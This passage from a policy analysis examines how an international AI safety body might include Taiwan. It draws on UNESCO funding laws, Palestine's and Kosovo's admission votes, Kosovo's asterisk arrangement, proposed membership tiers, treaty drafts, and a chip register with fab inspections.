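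The United States had been paying 22% of UNESCO's regular budget, or roughly $80 million a year. UNESCO suspended new programs for the rest of 2011 and appealed to other donors. The Obama administration wanted to keep paying, but Congress did not give it a waiver. In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference because of its unpaid dues. They had passed $550 million by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017).

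UNESCO has since become less dependent on American money. Its director-general said in 2025 that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018 and that she planned no layoffs over the latest American departure, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO*. The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* put the US contribution by then at $75 million a year, or 8% of the total budget. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 22%, which was a share of the regular budget, because the total budget also includes donations.

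The United States has left UNESCO twice and is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. It withdrew in 1984 and returned in 2003. The first Trump administration announced another withdrawal in 2017, and Israel said it would leave too. The Biden administration rejoined in 2023, after Congress allowed a waiver. An earlier House version of the waiver required the president to certify that rejoining would help "counter Chinese influence" or serve other national interests, according to Jewish Insider's *House Appropriations bill opens door for UNESCO reentry* (2022). The second Trump administration announced the third withdrawal in July 2025, UN News (2025) reported.

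Palestine's admission clearly caused the funding cut, but it only partly explains the American departures from UNESCO, the first of which came 27 years before the admission. In 2017 the State Department cited anti-Israel bias, a need for reform, and the unpaid dues that had resulted from the funding laws. In 2025 its spokesperson called Palestine's admission "highly problematic" but also complained of "divisive social and cultural causes", according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department pulls UNESCO membership*. The White House also objected to Chinese influence in the organization. IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that American disengagement helped that influence grow.

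### What Palestine gained

UNESCO membership gave Palestine a vote and helped it put forward World Heritage sites. In 2017 UNESCO's heritage committee listed the Old City of Hebron in association with Palestine, and the American ambassador to the UN called the listing an "affront to history". Membership also made Palestine eligible to join three other UN agencies without a further vote. It first used this eligibility several years later, when it joined the industrial development agency, UNIDO, in 2018. It also joined the UN's trade and development body and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

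Palestine still has broad support at UNESCO. In October 2026 the Executive Board unanimously adopted two resolutions in its favor, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UNESCO adopte à l’unanimité deux résolutions en faveur de la Palestine* (2026). But a recognized seat does not guarantee that a delegation can attend meetings. A month earlier the United States had barred the Palestinian delegation from the General Assembly in New York, and 152 countries rejected the decision, according to *152 countries reject US decision to bar Palestinian delegation* (2026) from WAFA, the Palestinian state news agency. Taiwan, a WTO member, had a similar problem when Cameroon hosted the ministerial conference.

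Further applications could also cost the Palestinians money. The US spending law for 2023 barred economic aid to the Palestinian Authority if Palestinians gained full membership in the UN or another specialized agency, except through an agreement with Israel, according to FMEP (2023), a Washington foundation that follows Middle East legislation.

### Could the funding laws reach an AI body?

Whether the United States could fund an AI body that admitted Palestine depends on how closely the body is tied to the UN and on what it calls its members. A new specialized agency, with the same legal position as the World Health Organization, would come under both Section 410 and Section 414. If it admitted Palestine as a state, American contributions would have to stop unless Congress allowed a waiver. Admitting "jurisdictions" instead of states would probably avoid Section 410, which applies only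 to membership "as a state". It might not avoid Section 414, which concerns the PLO's standing rather than its title. An ordinary observer seat without a vote should trigger neither.

A body founded by a separate treaty would be harder to classify because Section 410 does not define "affiliated organization". The same doubt arose when Palestine joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the US government said it would review whether its laws applied. The Heritage Foundation's *Palestinian Push Hurts the Palestinian People and the U.N. Organizations They Join* opposed the Palestinian applications but still described the convention's inspectorate as not specifically a UN organization.

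Section 410 does not name the Palestinians, so in principle it could also apply to Kosovo or Taiwan. In practice, its application seems to depend on whether Washington regards the applicant as a state. The United States recognizes Kosovo and continued to support the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, both specialized agencies, after they admitted it. Taiwan would be a more awkward case because Washington does not recognize it, but Congress wants the IMF to admit Taiwan and would hardly defund the IMF for doing so. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *Denial of membership or other status in Fund for Palestine Liberation Organization* opposes even observer status for the PLO at IMF meetings.

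These laws stop payments but don't bar participation. At UNESCO, however, the United States lost its vote within about two years because of unpaid dues. If an AI body had a similar rule, the United States could lose its vote on standards for models that American companies build.

### Kosovo's record in admission votes

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The United States and most EU members recognize it, but Serbia, Russia, China and five EU members do not. Russia and China can veto its entry to the UN.

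Kosovo joined the IMF and the World Bank in June 2009. The IMF weights votes largely by the size of each member's economy, which helped Kosovo because the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the UK recognized it. IMF membership made Kosovo eligible to join the World Bank. Kosovo has done worse in organizations where each member has one vote.

| Application | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast |
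|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine to UNESCO, 2011 | 107 | 14 | 52 | 88% |
| Kosovo to UNESCO, 2015 | 92 | 50 | 29 | 65% |
| Palestine to Interpol, 2017 | 75 | 24 | 34 | 76% |
| Kosovo to Interpol, 2018 | 68 | 51 | 16 | 57% |

Both organizations admitted Palestine and rejected Kosovo under the same rule, which required two-thirds of the votes cast. Kosovo missed joining UNESCO by three votes. Palestine succeeded because more governments supported it and fewer were willing to vote against it. How well each applicant governed its territory does not explain the difference, since Kosovo's government controlled most of its territory more firmly than the Palestinian Authority controlled its own.

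Israel opposed Palestine's entry to Interpol, which has excluded Taiwan since 1984. Israel feared that Palestinian officials would leak sensitive police information or use Interpol's notices against Israelis. Interpol is outside the UN system, so neither American funding law clearly applied, and admitting Palestine had no obvious financial cost.

Serbia campaigned against Kosovo's application, arguing that Kosovo is not a state, and worried that Kosovo would seek the arrest of Serbian officials. Kosovo's government argued that criminals benefit when police forces cannot exchange information directly. After losing the 2018 vote, it blamed Serbia, and the next day it raised tariffs on Serbian and Bosnian goods to 100%. The tariffs lasted until 2020. The failed application did more visible damage to relations between Kosovo and its neighbors than to the organization.

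### Kosovo with an asterisk

Until 2012 the UN mission in Kosovo, UNMIK, signed regional agreements on Kosovo's behalf. On 24 February that year, after almost a year of talks run by the EU, Kosovo and Serbia agreed that Kosovo would attend regional meetings "on its own account", speak for itself and sign new agreements. Its name would be "Kosovo*", with a footnote beginning "This designation is without prejudice to positions on status". The agreement's full text is in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, under the title *Regional Representation (Technical Dialogue Agreement)*.

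The rest of the footnote refers to two documents, one useful to each side, so each government could read the footnote as consistent with its own position. UN Security Council Resolution 1244, from 1999, put Kosovo under UN administration and reaffirmed the territorial integrity of Yugoslavia, which then included Serbia. The International Court of Justice's 2010 opinion found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law.

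Both governments also made concessions. The Italian research institute IAI noted that Kosovo stopped using the word "Republic" at these meetings. Serbia had to sit with Kosovo's officials without UNMIK speaking for them, although UNMIK kept its rights under older agreements and could still attend some meetings. Serbia probably agreed mainly to become a candidate for EU membership, which it did a week later.

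For months after the arrangement began, Serbian officials boycotted or walked out of meetings that included Kosovo, according to Eurasia Review's *Serbia Unblocks Participation At Regional Forums*. The two sides disagreed about whether the nameplate should carry the whole footnote or only the asterisk. Later in 2012 the Serbian government told its officials to accept a nameplate with the asterisk if every accompanying document printed the footnote where Kosovo's name first appeared. Serbia still called Kosovo's government "interim institutions" in the instruction, so it had accepted the format without changing its view of Kosovo's status.

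Nobody could compel either side to comply. The EU promised to monitor the agreement, but PA-X records no specific enforcement mechanism. The EU did have leverage, because both governments hoped to join it. No outside power has comparable leverage over both Beijing and Taipei.

Kosovo's chief negotiator had predicted that the footnote would soon disappear. Four years later it was still in use, though inconsistently, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo still dogged by status-neutral asterisk*. At a regional youth conference, Kosovo's minister was the only one with an asterisk after the country's name, but Kosovo still took part and signed the documents for a new regional youth office with the same asterisk. Telegrafi's *EU Committee of the Regions removes Kosovo's footnote* reports that this one EU body has since dropped the footnote.

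On balance the arrangement worked. Some meetings were disrupted and organizers had to take great care over printed materials, but Kosovo could speak and sign for itself. Unlike a substitute name such as "Chinese Taipei", the arrangement let Kosovo keep its ordinary name, and an organization can remove the footnote later without renaming anyone. The arrangement covered only regional cooperation. It did not stop Serbia from opposing Kosovo at UNESCO in 2015 or at Interpol in 2018, because a without-prejudice clause leaves every government free to contest status elsewhere.

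### Information, standards and compliance

Membership in Interpol gave Palestinian police direct access to its communications network and databases, while Kosovo's police still depend on UNMIK to pass on their requests. No public figure seems to exist for how often Palestinian police use this access or how quickly others respond. The footnote allowed Kosovo's officials to attend regional meetings, but it is unclear what information they received there.

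UNESCO offers a small example of influence over AI standards. As a member, Palestine had a formal say in the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO adopted in 2021, when the United States was not a member, but there is no clear example of Palestinian wording in the text. The recommendation has had some practical use. In 2024 UNESCO helped 60 member countries include AI ethics in their laws and policies, according to JURIST's *US pulls out of third UN organization to pursue ‘national interests’* (2025).

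The IMF provides the best evidence on compliance. Its staff regularly review Kosovo's economy, and when Kosovo borrows, they check whether it has met agreed targets before the IMF releases the next payment. UNESCO has no comparable inspections, and the footnote agreement did not create any.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for an AI inspectorate, because its members must declare relevant chemicals and facilities and admit inspectors. Palestine accepted those duties when it joined. But Israel, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, controls most access to Palestinian territory, so inspectors invited by Palestine might still need Israel's permission to enter.

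## How tiers for an AI safety body could be drafted

Researchers have proposed membership tiers for AI safety institutes and drafted treaties that depend on Taiwan's chip factories. Drafters could start from this work, but they would have to adapt it before Taiwan could take part.

### Core, associate and observer

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers for the network now called NAAIMES, shortly before its first meeting in November 2024. The authors, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted the network to grow without losing its ability to do advanced technical work.

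| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an AI safety institute or similar body | Vote, lead working groups, see all shared material | Join all activities, help run the network, keep strong cybersecurity |
| Associate | Countries whose safety work is at an early stage | Join working groups, see some shared material, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
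| Observer | Other countries, international organizations, universities and companies | Join particular projects, see selected material | Give expert advice |

Adan and colleagues had two difficult cases in mind, China and AI companies. The associate tier could include a country that does serious safety work but that core members hesitate to work with for geopolitical reasons. If members did not want the Chinese government to take part at all, they could invite institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab as observers. Companies could join only as observers, mainly in groups that need their expertise and that they are unlikely to capture.

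The proposal does not mention Taiwan, which fits badly into these tiers. Core members might keep China at a distance because they distrust its government. Their problem with Taiwan is different, because many of them cooperate with its government but none recognizes it as a state. A single ranking cannot separate distrust from non-recognition. If members made Taiwan an associate to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, it could lose access to sensitive test results even if nobody doubted its security. The two upper tiers are also for "countries". That word need not exclude Taiwan, since the European Union is already a member, but a different one would avoid a dispute.

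Adan and colleagues also suggest trying out new participants in working groups that last for only one project, so that any difficulties end with the project. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center could start this way, perhaps with tests in traditional Chinese, but it would have to win access again for each new project.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Its assessors would check whether a jurisdiction had put international standards into law and could enforce them, much as assessors do for anti-money-laundering standards. In one version, governments would license large AI models, the firms that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centers would also have to account for all the chips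 they bought from manufacturers.

Jurisdictions that failed certification would lose trade. Other jurisdictions would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified place, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to it. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification, so that a government that let in uncertified products could lose its own certificate.

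It is uncertain whether Taiwan could be a "jurisdiction" in this sense. The proposal refers to "state jurisdictions", and the three organizations it is modeled on treat Taiwan differently. FATF's regional group grades Taiwan, whereas the international aviation and maritime organizations, both UN agencies, exclude it. But the method does not require statehood. Assessors need a government that can make and enforce rules, and importers need to know the result. Trager and colleagues note that certification would not need powers granted by treaty and that the organization could be an independent non-profit. Its founders could therefore drop the word "state" without changing the design much.

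Keeping the word would penalize Taiwan for something it cannot fix. Importers would have to reject Taiwanese products that relied on locally developed AI, however strict Taiwan's rules were. In practice they would probably make an exception, because they need Taiwan's chips. Taiwan would then keep its trade even though no assessor had examined its rules, which would be bad for safety.

### What the treaty proposals contain on Taiwan

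Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA with a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export the most advanced chips to states that failed the inspectorate's standards. Belfield lists Taiwan among the "key compute producer states" and thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in the agreement.

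Calling Taiwan a state skips a difficult step, because none of the other governments recognizes it as one. Losing access to chips, the penalty for non-compliance, is also a weak incentive for Taiwan because it makes them. Members would have more leverage through the machines that Taiwan's chipmakers import, especially the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

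The commentary on the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles without signing it. Taiwan would also accept routine inspections and "challenge" inspections, which parties to the treaty can request if they suspect a breach. This arrangement is modeled on Taiwan's nuclear safeguards agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

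The nuclear precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan, but it is weaker evidence that governments could create such an arrangement now. Taiwan's government concluded both of its safeguards agreements while the United States still recognized it. The Republic of China also ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when it still held China's UN seat, although the commentary describes Taiwan as never having signed the treaty. The IAEA and the United States continued existing commitments, whereas an AI body would have to negotiate new ones with a government that most of its members do not recognize. The exchange of letters that widened the IAEA's access in 1998 is a closer precedent, although it too built on an existing relationship.

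The articles of the draft treaty do not yet match the commentary. Under Article I, only parties may operate AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Taiwan would not be a party, so TSMC's ordinary business would break the rule. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside a party state. A clause treating Taiwan as a party for these purposes would solve both problems.

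The veto is a harder problem. A technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, and each member of the Executive Council could veto that body's decisions. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Beijing could therefore apparently block individual shipments from Taiwan. It might also be able to stop production by vetoing the monitoring plan, because factories must stop making AI chips if monitoring is not in place. The draft is only an example for negotiators to revise, but Taipei would be unwise to accept inspections without changes to these provisions.

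### Who qualifies, and under what name

Drafters who wanted to include Taiwan would have to settle who qualifies, under what name, who decides and how often, which rights participants have, and which duties they accept. It is better to settle these separately, because a concession on the name need not reduce anyone's access to information. The sample clauses marked as illustrations do not come from any existing agreement.

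An AI body could define some participants by what they control, as the WTO and the newer fisheries commissions do:

> *Illustration:* A participant is a State, or another jurisdiction that makes and enforces its own rules on advanced AI or AI chips and that no other government can in practice overrule. Its duties cover the territory it administers.

The condition about overruling would exclude California and Hong Kong, which have their own laws but can be overruled by Washington and Beijing respectively. The last sentence means Beijing's signature would not cover the chip factories in Hsinchu, Taiwan.

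This definition might still admit Somaliland, and governments with separatist disputes could reject it for that reason. The Atlantic tuna commission's members addressed this worry by limiting their category to Taiwan. An AI body could instead require a jurisdiction to host a chip factory or data center above a certain size, which would tie entry to what inspectors need to see. Kosovo and Palestine would probably not qualify, so they would be left out if the body also shared the benefits of AI or warned participants about dangerous models.

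A clause on names has to cover more than the list of participants, as Taiwan's experience with Cameroon's travel documents showed:

> *Illustration:* All lists, badges, visas and documents use the names in Annex A. A name changes only with the consent of the participant it refers to. No name or act under this agreement affects any government's position on the status of a territory.

"Chinese Taipei" would be the easiest name to agree on, because Beijing has accepted it elsewhere. The clause could not force a host's border officials to admit delegates, so the body should also let delegates who are turned away vote remotely.

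### Who decides, and how often

A participant that needs a new invitation every year can lose its place even if each renewal is likely. If the chance of renewal is always *p*, and each decision is independent of the others, then the chance of surviving *n* renewals is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of survival = *p*ⁿ

With a 90% chance of renewal each year, the chance of ten renewals in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table compares this with other rules, using assumed probabilities.

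| Rule | Chance of keeping the place at each step | Steps in ten years | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly invitation | 90% | 10 | 35% |
| Yearly invitation in friendlier conditions | 95% | 10 | 60% |
| Five-year term | 90% | 2 | 81% |
| Standing status, with a removal attempt in one year out of ten that succeeds one time in five | 98% | 10 | 82% |

The five-year term may look better here than it would in practice, since opponents would probably fight harder over a longer invitation.

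Renewals are not really independent either. The World Health Assembly invited Taiwan eight years in a row and then left it out for ten. Suppose instead that relations with Beijing are equally likely to stay good or bad for the whole decade, and that the yearly chance of renewal is 99% if they are good and 81% if they are bad. The average yearly chance is still 90%, but the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 51%. If relations are bad, that chance is only 12%, so Taiwan would be most likely to lose its seat when it had the fewest other ways to exchange warnings with China.

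With standing status there is no renewal to refuse, and drafters could also limit the grounds for removal:

> *Illustration:* A jurisdiction keeps its status until it withdraws or a two-thirds majority of the members voting revokes that status because of a serious breach that inspectors have recorded.

### Which rights, and which duties

A tier could, for example, give a jurisdiction the right to receive draft rules and alerts at the same time as members. The jurisdiction could also propose text, vote on rules for the kinds of facility it hosts, and take disputes to binding arbitration.

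> *Illustration (duties):* A jurisdiction has the same duties as a member and owes them to every participant. It reports on listed facilities, admits the body's inspectors, and makes these duties binding in its own law.

Owing duties to every participant avoids the weakness of Taiwan's place in Pax Silica, where its promises run only to Washington.

Critics could object that any lower tier imposes duties on Taiwan without a proper vote. This is a fair objection to an arrangement like the Atlantic tuna commission's, which cut Taiwan's catch limit in 2005 without giving it a vote. A vote limited to rules on chip factories would answer much of the objection, because those rules would burden Taiwan most. Under the draft treaty, for example, the technical body could restrict research on better ways to make AI chips, which is central to TSMC's business. The draft would also leave Germany and Japan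 without a vote, at least at first, since only the Executive Council makes the main decisions. The council could invite other parties to its discussions, but Taiwan would be excluded from these too unless the drafters changed the wording.

A tier could also reward pressure from Beijing. If members give Taiwan fewer rights than its capabilities justify because Beijing objects, Beijing learns that objecting works. This is a good argument against accepting a weak tier too quickly, but a weak one against tiers in general, since excluding Taiwan completely would reward the pressure even more. Taiwan's weak tier at the Atlantic tuna commission has lasted since 1999. If an AI body offered only a yearly observer seat, Taiwan might do better to hold out for standing access to alerts, especially while the founders still needed its factories.

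### A chip register with factory inspections

Suppose an AI body decided to register all advanced AI chips and inspect the factories that make them. Belfield thinks a basic register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The US government could require the five American companies to report, but the body would need Taipei's help to check TSMC's figures at the source.

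Inspectors could use a version of the IAEA's material accounts:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + working chips made − shipments − chips destroyed under supervision − closing stock

The number of working chips made would be the hardest figure to check, because many chips on a wafer are faulty. The share that works is called the yield. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, makes 420,000 working chips at a yield of 70%. If it reports a yield of 65%, it declares only 390,000, and the other 30,000 are left off the register as supposed scrap. If each matched an Nvidia H100, they would fill 1,875 clusters of 16, about the largest size that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

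Inspectors would therefore need to count rejected chips as well as shipped ones. The draft already treats a defective AI chip as a working one until someone certifies its destruction. Memory could provide another check, because AI chips contain stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only two or three companies make in quantity. If inspectors knew how many stacks each type of chip used, they could compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of finished chips. The delivery figures would work much like Canada's separate reports of its shipments to Taiwan's research reactor.

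The inspectors could do much of this work in Taiwan. Its chip industry covers the entire chain of production, as the Stimson Center notes, so they could often follow a wafer there from the fab through testing and packaging. A chip sent to Arizona or Malaysia for its last steps would need records both in Taiwan and at its destination.

| Subject | What Taiwan would have to do | What Taiwan would need in return |
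|---|---|---|
| Register | Report wafers, yields, scrap and shipments | A copy of its entries and notice if its chips go missing abroad |
| Inspections | Open fabs and packaging plants | Secrecy for TSMC's methods and the right to refuse particular inspectors |
| Exports | Give 14 days' notice of transfers, as in the draft treaty | Approval by default unless the body finds a specific risk |
| Equipment | Show that new machines stay where declared | The same access to chipmaking machines as members |
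| Rule changes | Apply new rules at its factories | A vote on those rules and time to adapt |
| Disputes | Continue inspections while a case is pending | Binding arbitration, with the right to name an arbitrator |

Taiwan's representative and the body's director-general could sign a one-page arrangement modeled on the Pacific tuna commission's, so that no other government would have to sign a document with Taipei. Taiwan's cabinet would need to back the arrangement, because the economics ministry controls exports but not visas. The legislature would probably have to give inspectors a right of entry and legal immunity. TSMC and the body could sign a separate agreement on trade secrets.

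The choice of inspectors would be more contentious than the signatures. The draft treaty gives the United States and China parallel roles in verification, and inspectors from both would have to approve medium-sized AI training runs in person. Taipei would be very reluctant to let Chinese government inspectors into TSMC's fabs, because China wants the same technology for its own chip industry. The body could instead employ its own inspectors and send people from third countries. Sealed cameras and counters could send the same figures to Washington and Beijing simultaneously. The draft already allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive data centers, and this approach could extend to fabs.

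The United States would also be a less suitable guarantor than it was in the nuclear case, when Washington and Beijing both wanted to prevent a Taiwanese bomb. American companies are the largest customers for Taiwan's AI chips, so Beijing would have little reason to trust American inspectors to count them. The Netherlands and Japan might be better guarantors because they could withhold chipmaking machines and servicing if Taiwan stopped inspections. But they would have to promise this in advance, and their equipment makers would lose business if the two governments followed through.

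### If a member objects

Drafters should assume that China, or a government close to it, will object to Taiwan's participation at some point. The register should not stop working when this happens:

Under an illustrative rule, an objection would not suspend a jurisdiction's status, inspections or shipments. If members could not agree on new measures, the last agreed measures would continue.

If a member objected, the secretariat would record its statement and ask whether the member was alleging a breach. A complaint about status would go no further, because the without-prejudice clause would already protect the member's legal position. If the member alleged that chips were missing, inspectors would investigate and report to everyone, including Taiwan. Members could vote on removing Taiwan only after that report.

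The timing of Taiwan's admission would matter a great deal in a body that decides by consensus. Under the draft treaty, existing arrangements stay in place when members of the Executive Council disagree. China could therefore block Taiwan's status if the council had to settle it later, but could not remove it from the founding text without American agreement. Taiwan's arrangement should take effect on the same day as the treaty, just as China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined APEC together. The drafters would also have to exempt Taiwan's inspections and routine shipments from the council's veto.

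Beijing might refuse to join on these terms. How much that would matter depends on the body's purpose. Belfield considers an inspectorate of American allies without China more likely than one that includes it. Such a body could admit Taiwan more freely, but it could not inspect Chinese data centers. The draft treaty treats both the United States and China as indispensable, so its supporters would probably concede much of Taiwan's formal status to get China to sign.

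Beijing would also have a reason to accept inspections in Taiwan. According to the draft, without mandatory monitoring, "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips". Figures from TSMC's factories would be some of the best evidence of how many chips American companies were receiving. China accepted IAEA inspections in Taiwan when they served its security, and it might do so again under a modest name. It would be much less likely to accept Taiwan as a core member.

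China could also join and later withdraw. Drafters could require a long notice period and keep the inspection agreement with Taiwan separate from China's membership, so that inspectors could stay in the fabs and keep counting chips. But the United States might stop limiting its own AI development after China left.

### Doing without a tier

A bilateral deal between Washington and Taipei would be quicker. The two already cooperate on chips and export controls, and Taiwan could promise to report TSMC's output without asking any other government to take a position on its status. This may be good enough for tracing smuggled chips, but it would not work well for an agreement between rivals, because Beijing would receive figures about American companies from the United States and one of its closest partners. Japan and the Netherlands would also have no right to inspect anything. A bilateral deal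 could still serve as a trial if Washington and Taipei used methods that an international body could later take over.

Taiwan could also set up its own AI body, as it did for disaster management. Huljak reports that the World Alliance for Disaster Management has 13 founding members: Taiwan, 11 of its diplomatic allies and Somaliland. Agencies and other organizations from countries that do not recognize Taiwan are among its 17 observers and 11 partners, and can still join the planned training, exercises and information exchange.

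This reverses the usual arrangement, since Taiwan is a full member and organizations from most recognized states have a lower status. An AI body built this way could hardly make rules for American, Japanese or European companies, because organizations from those places would attend without being members. But it could teach future inspectors how a fab works and let them practice counting wafers and rejects on a production line.
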